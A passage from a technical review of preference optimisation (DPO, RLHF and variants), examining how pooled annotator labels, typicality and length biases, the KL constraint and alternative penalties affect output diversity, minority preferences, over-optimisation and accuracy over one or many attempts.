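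| Win rate in the dataset | 0.85 | 99.9% |

DPO can separate style from content only if the two vary independently in enough of the preference pairs. Otherwise, it may almost eliminate a style that most annotators prefer.

### Pooled annotators and Borda count

Developers usually pool labels from many people without giving the model each labeller's identity. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context. They prove that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

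The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward that can take any value for each response. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the predicted and observed win rates of each response $a$ match:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a \succ b)$$

If the sums include a comparison of $a$ with itself, which counts as half a win, the left side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every response. A response with a higher average win rate therefore has a higher reward. DPO fits its implicit reward with the same loss, so the result applies to DPO under the same assumptions.

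The winner is not always the majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and each annotator always chooses according to their own ranking. The table gives the fitted rewards, with B's set to zero, and the optimal probabilities if the reference model assigns all three responses equal probability.

| Response | First choice of | Average win rate against the others | Fitted reward | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ |
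|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | −0.31 | 38% | 5% |
| B | 40% | 0.7 | 0 | 51% | 95% |
| C | 0% | 0.2 | −1.55 | 11% | under 0.0001% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have a probability of 98% at $\beta = 0.1$, but including C, which nobody ranks first, makes B more probable than A.

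With two responses, the Borda winner is always the majority's choice, so the amplification formula is exact. With more than two, Slocum and colleagues use the share of people who like each response best, which would again give A 98%. That extension requires the pooled choices to follow the Plackett–Luce model, which they do not in this example.

Pooling can also favour inoffensive responses over divisive ones. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues number the responses from 0 to 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half of the people value a response at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. Response 0.9 therefore has an average value of 0.9 but wins only half of its comparisons, while response 0.5 wins 60% of them. The fitted reward followed the win rates closely, so it ranked response 0.9 below response 0.5.

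Comparisons also record which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the few who need it benefit greatly. A model trained on the pooled labels learns to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

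They also tested pooling on language-based reward models, using a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for a model trained on both. The model trained on both was 68% accurate on helpfulness comparisons, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model. Pooling thus produced a compromise between the two criteria.

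### One reward for groups with different tastes

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They give a lower bound on how much worse a model trained on that shared reward scores on a group's objective than a model trained for that group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive, as its share of the annotators falls and as $\beta$ falls. The printed bound is proportional to the group's distinctiveness, but the outlined proof squares this quantity, so the exact rate is doubtful.

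The theorem establishes less than the word "impossibility" suggests. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, no single model can be ideal for both, however it is trained. Chakraborty and colleagues' alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, also produces a single model. It groups annotators by their choices, fits a reward for each group, and trains the model to improve the result for whichever group is worst off.

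The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2 to continue film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% chose the more positive continuation and 20% chose the shorter one. Training with a single reward produced positive but wordy text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short.

Majority amplification alone does not explain this, because the majority did not object to short reviews. If length and sentiment were unrelated, the shorter response would win about 60% of all comparisons, since the minority always chose it and the majority chose it half the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, that would make the optimum strongly favour short responses. Perhaps longer reviews also tended to be more positive, or the model did not learn the weaker signal.

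In the second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu2-7B, an instruction-tuned model. They replaced human annotators with GPT-4, prompted it to apply the preferences of two different groups, and varied the groups' relative size. They repeated the comparison for three pairs of groups. In the table, reward accuracy is for the first pair, and win rates are against the original Tulu model, as judged by GPT-4 when prompted with each minority's preferences.

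| Majority to minority | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Minority win rate, first pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 44% | 52% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 48% | 49% | 47% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 60% | 56% | 56% |

With a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1, the reward model matched the minority's preferences less than half the time. After preference training, the language model did worse for the minority than it had before. Majority win rates stayed between 52% and 58% in all the single-reward runs. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance, but results for the minority got worse in all three pairs.

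These results show that a minority can lose influence when the reward is fitted, before the KL constraint has any effect. They do not show whether DPO increases or reduces this loss of influence. They also measure how well the outputs suit each group, not how varied the outputs are.

### Average welfare

A model can neglect a minority and still serve people well on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine whether preference optimisation meets this weaker standard. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

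Each user values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x) - u(y)))$. The parameter $s$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL constraint.) If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

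At $s = 5$, this is about 2.5. The limit exists because the logistic function flattens out, so a very strong preference produces only slightly more consistent choices than a moderate one.

For example, suppose 15% of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 85% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. With $s = 5$, B wins 53% of comparisons, although A has an average utility of 0.15 and B only 0.085. If the reference model gives both the same probability, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives B 77% of the time. Its average utility is then 0.10, two thirds of the utility from always giving A.

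Without a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the limit above, or 6.4 at $s = 5$. With a constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in $s$. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so it has the same distortion. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a model that no other model within the same KL distance can beat more than half the time. It achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the constraint.

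The exponential result depends on an unusual mismatch, in which most comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never gives. Fitting the reward accurately to those comparisons makes it less accurate for the comparison between the two responses the model can realistically choose. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can be as bad when the reference model generates the pairs, as in the standard recipe.

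High welfare also does not guarantee high diversity. Without a KL limit, a model that always gives the response with the best average utility has a distortion of 1 and no variety.

### Annotators' preference for familiar text

A common style can also gain ground when annotators agree with one another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and that this typicality bias in the labels is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They model the reward as

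$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta} \exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimum now gives extra weight to the reference model's probabilities. When two responses are equally good, it shifts probability towards the more typical one instead of keeping their original proportions.

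To estimate $\alpha$, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of responses, matched on prompt and correctness rating, and tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a reported uncertainty of 0.07.

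With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. Three equally good responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have optimal probabilities of 0.97, 0.03 and 0.002.

This calculation probably overstates the effect on long responses. The estimate uses log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the reward rises by 0.57 for each unit of average log-likelihood per token, the exponent for a 200-token response is only $1 + 0.57/(0.1 \times 200) = 1.03$. The bias could still matter for whole styles. If texts in one style average 0.5 more log-likelihood per token than equally good texts in another, the odds of the first style rise by a factor of 17.

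Matching on correctness also does not control for other qualities. Predictable text may be clearer or better organised, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects real helpfulness. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more preference data would not remove a true typicality bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, for example, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over ordinary prompts. This is good evidence that preference-trained models can still produce varied text. It does not identify the cause of the narrowing, because the prompt might help regardless of why the usual answer had become dominant.

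### Longer answers

Response length provides more direct evidence that DPO magnifies a small stylistic preference. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets of human preferences. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in dialogue and 38 against 35 in summarisation. The DPO-trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range in the data. Answers grew longer as $\beta$ was reduced from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.05.

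Amplification predicts this if the implicit reward rises steadily with length. Suppose that 55% of the time, labellers prefer a response that is 50 tokens longer than the alternative. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of the longer response by 7.4. If the same reward per token extends beyond the lengths in the data, every further 50 tokens multiplies the odds by 7.4 again.

Park and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty per token from the reward, which adds a term to the DPO margin:

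$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the penalty and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A chosen response that is longer than the rejected one starts with a larger margin, so training raises its probability less.

With the penalty, models trained at a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those from models trained at $\beta = 0.5$ without it. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were higher by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% in summarisation. These models also had a higher KL divergence from the reference model. Developers can therefore correct a stylistic bias without tightening the KL constraint, but they have to identify the bias first.

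Later that year, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization (2024)* argued that the loss itself is sensitive to length, in addition to any bias in the labels. This may be partly because log-ratios are summed over tokens. Raising the log-ratio by 0.02 per token adds 4 to the total for a 200-token response but only 2 for a 100-token one. The paper's modified loss shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance. If the loss favours length, annotators' tastes are not the only cause of longer answers. An increase in average length also doesn't necessarily reduce variety, since long answers can differ from one another as much as short ones.

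### When favouring the majority removes errors

Some disagreement between annotators is error, and reproducing it would make the model worse. Slocum and colleagues accept some overweighting of the majority for this reason. They report a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the dialogue dataset they used, and note that researchers attribute much of it to random noise.

If raters disagree on 37% of pairs only because each makes independent mistakes, each is wrong about 24% of the time. A model that matched the label proportions would give the worse response about a quarter of the time. The DPO optimum would give it about once in 77,000 samples, at $\beta = 0.1$ and with equal reference probabilities.

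But the disagreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and about 24% of people had the opposite taste. The optimum would then suppress a real minority to the same extent. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single label per pair, but they could by asking the same people twice, because random errors would make some answers change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from unusual cases, a reward fitted to pooled preferences ranks responses by their average value if the variation between annotators is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each one. This condition fails when people disagree much more about some responses than others, as with the divisive responses in their simulation.

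Favouring the majority is easiest to justify on factual questions, where one answer is correct and there is no benefit in a model repeating a mistake as often as people do. But amplification makes the most popular answer dominant whether or not it is true. If 60% of annotators share a misconception and the reference probabilities are again equal, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the misconception a probability of 98%.

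Averaging out errors also requires several labels per pair, or similar pairs to learn from. Otherwise, the model may learn and amplify a single rater's mistake.

### Evidence from trained models

The experiments on length show that DPO can magnify a style in a trained language model. The evidence on minority views is less direct. Chakraborty and colleagues found that PPO disadvantaged a minority, and Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models without training a language model on them. DPO fits pooled labels with the same loss as these reward models, so similar problems are likely, but its implicit reward may generalise differently.

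Studies that track diversity through training, such as Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, include DPO but rarely identify which views are lost. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that attributes the loss of variety to preference optimisation and finds that 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produce answers that all have the same meaning after alignment. Because TruthfulQA questions are built around misconceptions, that shared meaning may be the correct answer.

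A model may also repeat a style that a majority of annotators didn't prefer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The model could have learned the pattern from those examples even if annotators had never preferred it.

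To attribute the loss of a view to DPO, researchers need to know how often the model expressed it before training and what share of annotators favoured it. They could assign opposing preferences to two groups of annotators, vary the groups' sizes, and train copies of one reference model on the resulting labels at several values of $\beta$. If majority amplification is responsible, the minority's share of outputs should fall below its share of annotators as $\beta$ decreases, by roughly the amount the formula predicts. A similar fall when the groups are equal in size would suggest that the reference model or some other property of training was the cause.

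## Effects on accuracy in one attempt and in many

On questions with a right answer, losing variety matters only if it changes how often a model succeeds. Three claims about this are easy to confuse. The first is that an imperfect reference model limits the trained model's accuracy, which would mean that the constraint keeping the two models close is too tight. The second is that quality peaks early and then declines, which would mean that the constraint is too loose. The third is that narrower output improves a single attempt but makes repeated attempts less useful. Each claim needs its own evidence because any one could be true without the others.

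### Whether an imperfect reference model limits accuracy

A reference model may already match human preferences on some prompts and be far from them on others. Ideally, preference training would improve the model on the second group and leave it unchanged on the first. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO cannot do both, under mild assumptions about the labelled responses. Their theorem covers every loss, including IPO, that compares the two responses in a pair through an increasing function of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. All these losses apply the same regularisation to every prompt.

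For example, suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B on each of two prompts, and the ideal model would give A 80% of the time. The reference model does this on one prompt (the "good" prompt) but gives A only 20% of the time on the other (the "bad" prompt). The table shows how often the DPO optimum gives A.

| $\beta$ | Good prompt | Bad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 22% |
| 1 | 94% | 50% |
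| 0.5 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.1 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the model is exactly right on the bad prompt but gives A too often on the good one. If $\beta$ is large enough to prevent this, the model barely improves on the bad prompt.

Hu and colleagues describe the change on the good prompt as worse performance because they measure performance as distance from the ideal distribution. If A is the correct answer, the same change raises accuracy from 80% to 98%. The exact optimum for the true reward can't have a lower average reward than the reference model on any prompt, because staying at the reference would incur no penalty. The theorem therefore concerns the loss of minority responses more than a limit on accuracy.

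The constraint can still limit accuracy when $\beta$ is large. If the reference model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and 88% of labels favour it over the wrong one, the optimal model gives it 45% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 86% with $\beta = 0.5$ and almost always with $\beta = 0.1$. Hu and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, DPO's solution converges to a model that always gives the response people like best, provided that no preference is unanimous. The optimum itself therefore limits accuracy very little at the values of $\beta$ that developers normally use.

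### Replacing the reference model

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, start from the view that an imperfect reference model holds DPO back. They replace it with the "winning policy" $\pi_w$, the unknown distribution that produced the chosen responses, and also penalise responses that are likely under $\pi_l$, the distribution of rejected ones. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

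so the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ takes the place of the reference model. To estimate it, they train a second network, a discriminator, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. If the discriminator gives a response a probability $d$ of being a chosen one, the estimated ratio is $d/(1-d)$. The loss is then DPO's with the logarithm of this ratio in place of $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

The new reference anchors the model less than the phrase "winning policy" suggests. If one model generated both responses in every pair, a response that wins a share $w$ of its comparisons is $w/(1-w)$ times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. This ratio does not depend on how likely the model was to generate the response, so it measures preference a second time. Unlike a reference model, it does not favour fluent text over garbled text.

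Jang and colleagues tested the method on four combinations of model and training data, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of user instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers, and the length-controlled rates correct for its tendency to favour long ones.

| Starting model | DPO, raw | IRPO, raw | DPO, length-controlled | IRPO, length-controlled |
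|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct | 37.4% | 45.3% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama3-Instruct, second dataset | 46.0% | 51.2% | 46.6% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Base | 13.6% | 13.7% | 15.1% | 12.9% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 22.7% | 38.1% | 25.4% | 28.1% |

The largest gain the paper advertises, 15.4 points for Mistral-Instruct, is a raw difference. After the correction for length, it shrinks to 2.7 points, and for Mistral-Base IRPO does worse than DPO. A version of IRPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens beats DPO on the length-controlled rate in all four settings, by 2.3 to 5.7 points. However, that version changes both the reference and how the loss handles length, so the gain may not come from the new reference.

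Win rates in chat are also a poor measure of correctness. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 78.1% before preference training, 51.2% after DPO and 54.6% after IRPO. SimPO, which has no reference model, reached 56.6%, a much smaller gain over DPO than would be expected if the reference model had limited accuracy. The starting model was more accurate than all three models trained from it, so staying closer to it would have preserved accuracy.

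Slocum and colleagues adapted an existing DPO recipe for a 7-billion-parameter model and found that raising $\beta$ from the recipe's 0.01 to 0.1 substantially improved problem-solving, although they give no figures for the difference.

### Quality that peaks and then falls

Research on RLHF raises the opposite concern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second, imperfect one on its labels. Optimising a language model too far against the second reward model can lower the language model's score under the first, which is called over-optimisation. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that DPO would also over-optimise.

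Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. For each loss they tried seven values of $\beta$, made one pass through the data, and saved four intermediate checkpoints. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with those in the dataset.

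Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. The runs with the smallest $\beta$ reached their highest win rates after only a quarter of the data, then declined while their KL kept growing. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO at the same $\beta$, and with the largest model its win rate declined little or not at all.

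Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had proposed for reward scores:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a$ is three times $b$, for instance, the peak is at a KL of about 55. The full curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in quality, but they do not favour this curve over a quadratic in $d$.

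The implicit constraint seems to have had a real effect in these experiments. For all three losses, the KL at the end of training clearly depended on $\beta$, even though none of the losses computes a KL. But a weakly constrained model still passed its best point and then got worse. Correcting for answer length did not remove this decline, so longer answers were not its only cause.

The paper's appendix reports similar trends for Gemma2-2B on dialogue data. The timing of the peak may not carry over to other models and settings. In Li and colleagues' DPO runs at $\beta = 0.1$, for example, tripling the training budget barely changed the win rate. Two budgets at one setting are too few to trace a curve, but they show that extra training need not cause a steep fall.

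Developers also need to know when to stop training, and the training statistics are a poor guide. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs. The likelihood of the chosen responses was not a simple warning sign either, because win rates improved at first as it fell and declined only later. The SFT stage trained the reference model on those responses, so their average log-ratio is approximately minus the forward KL from the reference model, and almost any movement away from the reference lowers it.

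### Adding a likelihood term

One remedy adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1.

The DPO loss pushes up the chosen log-probability with a gradient of magnitude $\beta\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, while the gradient from the added likelihood term has a constant magnitude of $\alpha/|y_w|$. For a 200-token solution, these are 0.05 and 0.005 at the start of training. They become equal at a margin of about 2.9, above which the likelihood term is stronger. The likelihood term therefore acts mainly on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, where it penalises any further drop in the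 probability of the chosen response.

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired solutions that had the right final answer, as the chosen responses, with solutions that had a wrong one. They also added the human-written solutions to the chosen set so that it was never empty. After each round of training, the new model generated the next round's pairs. The table gives accuracy on the test problems when the model writes one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next token.

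| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 55.6% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6% |

The comparison between 61.8% and 73.1% is the most informative because both models learned from the same pairs. The gain also requires both parts of the loss. SFT on the chosen solutions raised the probability of the rejected ones by almost as much, whereas the combined loss made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

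When models were trained with DPO alone, the chosen solutions became less likely, and Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the lower accuracy of DPO alone. This seems to conflict with the summarisation experiments, in which win rates could improve while the chosen responses lost probability. The difference may lie in the tasks, since many different summaries can be good, but probability lost by a correct mathematical solution can easily go to an incorrect one.

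*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends the combination for reasoning, with equal weights on the two terms. It explains that a model trained with DPO may learn to recognise good solutions without learning to produce them, because the chosen responses might be unlike anything the model would write. This explanation fits the original experiment poorly, because the model had written most of the chosen solutions.

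Pang and colleagues did not test whether the likelihood term prevents a later decline. They chose the number of training steps by accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems, so they would have stopped before any decline. They also did not measure diversity, but their results for majority voting over 32 samples are indirect evidence of it. Voting raised the starting model's accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7%, removing about a third of its errors, and the final model's from 81.6% to 88.7%, removing nearly two fifths. The final model's answers therefore still varied enough for voting to help, unlike those of the final Olmo 3 Think model, which gained almost nothing.

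### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL constraint is the wrong way to prevent over-optimisation because it is too weak a penalty on responses that the data hardly cover. They propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the model's own outputs. KL averages only the logarithm of that ratio, so a response that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average instead of 1,000.

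This requires replacing the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the loss with $z + \log z$. The new loss also clips the difference between the two responses' values to a fixed range. The logarithm remains because it keeps every probability above zero, which DPO's change of variables requires. If rewards span a range $R$, the new optimum can make a response at most $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference model, up to a constant factor, compared with $\exp(R/\beta)$ under KL regularisation. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,026.

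The table shows the three-response example under both penalties, with $\beta = 0.1$, reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Penalty | Optimal probabilities | Equivalent number of equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| KL alone | 0.0001, 0.01, 0.99 | 1.06 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.005, 0.21, 0.79 | 1.7 |

The additional penalty thus also preserves some variety, although Huang and colleagues designed it for a different purpose. Their main result is a guarantee about reward. Let $\tilde\pi$ be any model one might hope to match, and let

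$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde\pi}\left[\frac{\tilde\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. With a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ preference pairs, the trained model's average reward falls short of $\tilde\pi$'s by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models under consideration and $V$ is a limit on the difference between two implicit rewards.

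$C$ describes only the model one wants to match. A model that produces only the best tenth of the reference model's responses has a $C$ of 10, so the guarantee relative to that model can be useful. DPO's guarantee, by contrast, depends on the largest value of $C$ among all the models that training could reach, which is again the problem of global coverage.

The guarantee requires that the reference model generate the pairs, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the network be able to represent the new optimum. The factor $e^{2R}$ is 7.4 when rewards span a range of 1, but 22,026 when they span 5. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that developers do not know. Huang and colleagues give a setting that avoids this problem, but the bound then grows in proportion to $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$.

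They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO does not give such a guarantee in general. This does not contradict Pang and colleagues' results, because the term in the proof raises the likelihood of responses sampled from the reference model, not of the chosen responses.

A penalty that prevents over-optimisation can also limit how much the model improves on the reference model. Suppose the correct answer has a reward of 1, the wrong one has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives the correct answer once in a thousand samples. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-constrained optimum gives the correct answer 96% of the time, and adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 0.9%. The stronger penalty prevents most of the possible improvement when the reward is right, but it also keeps the model from adopting a bad answer when the reward is an error learned from a few odd labels.

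### One attempt and many

Repeated attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 0.5 probability of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model scores higher with one attempt per problem, but with eight independent attempts the second scores 99.6% and the first still scores 60%.

Slocum and colleagues explain why such reversals occur only when accuracy is averaged over several problems. For a single problem with success rate $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. This rises with $p$, so a change that improves accuracy with one attempt at that problem also improves it with many. A trade-off appears when a change lowers $p$ on easy problems and raises it on hard ones. If $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 on one problem and rises from 0.01 to 0.02 on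 another, average accuracy drops from 25.5% to 21% with one attempt but rises from 86% to 96% with 128.

They illustrate how preference training could cause this with a geometry problem. Suppose 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work for this problem. They suggest that a DPO-trained model might keep trying constructions and failing. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy uses coordinates in 1.7% of attempts. Its chance of using them at least once is 13% in eight attempts and 89% in 128. Amplifying the majority preference this strongly wastes many attempts, but the model can still succeed.

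To test the effect, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy and the reference model separate weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They drew 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a harder set, and sampled 128 solutions to each problem. For GSM8K, they defined difficulty by how many samples a related model needed to find a correct answer, and counted a problem as hard if it took more than 64. For MATH, they used the dataset's own difficulty levels.

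The table gives accuracy in percent. The number in each Soft Preference Learning (SPL) column heading is the ratio $\alpha/\beta$; a ratio of 1 would be ordinary DPO. The "temp. 1.1" column gives results for the same DPO model sampled at a higher temperature.

| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | SPL 1.1, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | DPO temp. 1.1, 128 attempts | SPL 1.1, 128 attempts | SPL 1.2, 128 attempts |
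|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 34.2 | 24.3 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| GSM8K, medium | 9.0 | 5.8 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1.4 | 1.2 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, easy | 22.5 | 18.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 86.1 |
| MATH, medium | 5.4 | 3.4 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, hard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

Standard DPO was the most accurate method with one attempt at every level of difficulty. With 128 attempts, it was still the most accurate on medium problems and on easy ones, with the only clear exception being easy MATH problems, where a higher temperature did slightly better. Soft Preference Learning was the most accurate on hard problems with 128 attempts. On hard GSM8K problems, it beat DPO by about 10 percentage points, although DPO was slightly ahead with 16 attempts.

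The hard GSM8K results fit the proposed mechanism. If every hard problem had DPO's average success rate of 1.4% per attempt, 128 attempts at each would solve 84% of them. DPO solved only 49%, so its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of the problems. Soft Preference Learning had a lower average success rate but spread its successes across more problems. It also produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

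The size of the advantage is less certain. It appears at a ratio of 1.1, but at 1.2 Soft Preference Learning falls almost 6 points below DPO. On hard MATH problems the higher ratio does better, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which to choose. With 200 problems per dataset, split by difficulty, differences of a few points could be chance. When both methods used min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems. Better sampling can therefore provide some of the benefit without new training.

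The comparison also leaves out the SFT model from which both methods started, so it does not show that DPO reduced pass@128. It shows only that a less concentrated alternative to DPO can do better over many attempts at hard problems. UltraFeedback covers general chat as well as reasoning, so the results may not carry over to preference pairs built from correct and incorrect solutions, like those of Pang and colleagues.

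### Confidence in multiple-choice answers

A concentrated model can also be overconfident. A model is well calibrated if answers it assigns a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. If DPO amplifies majority preferences, it should also damage calibration.

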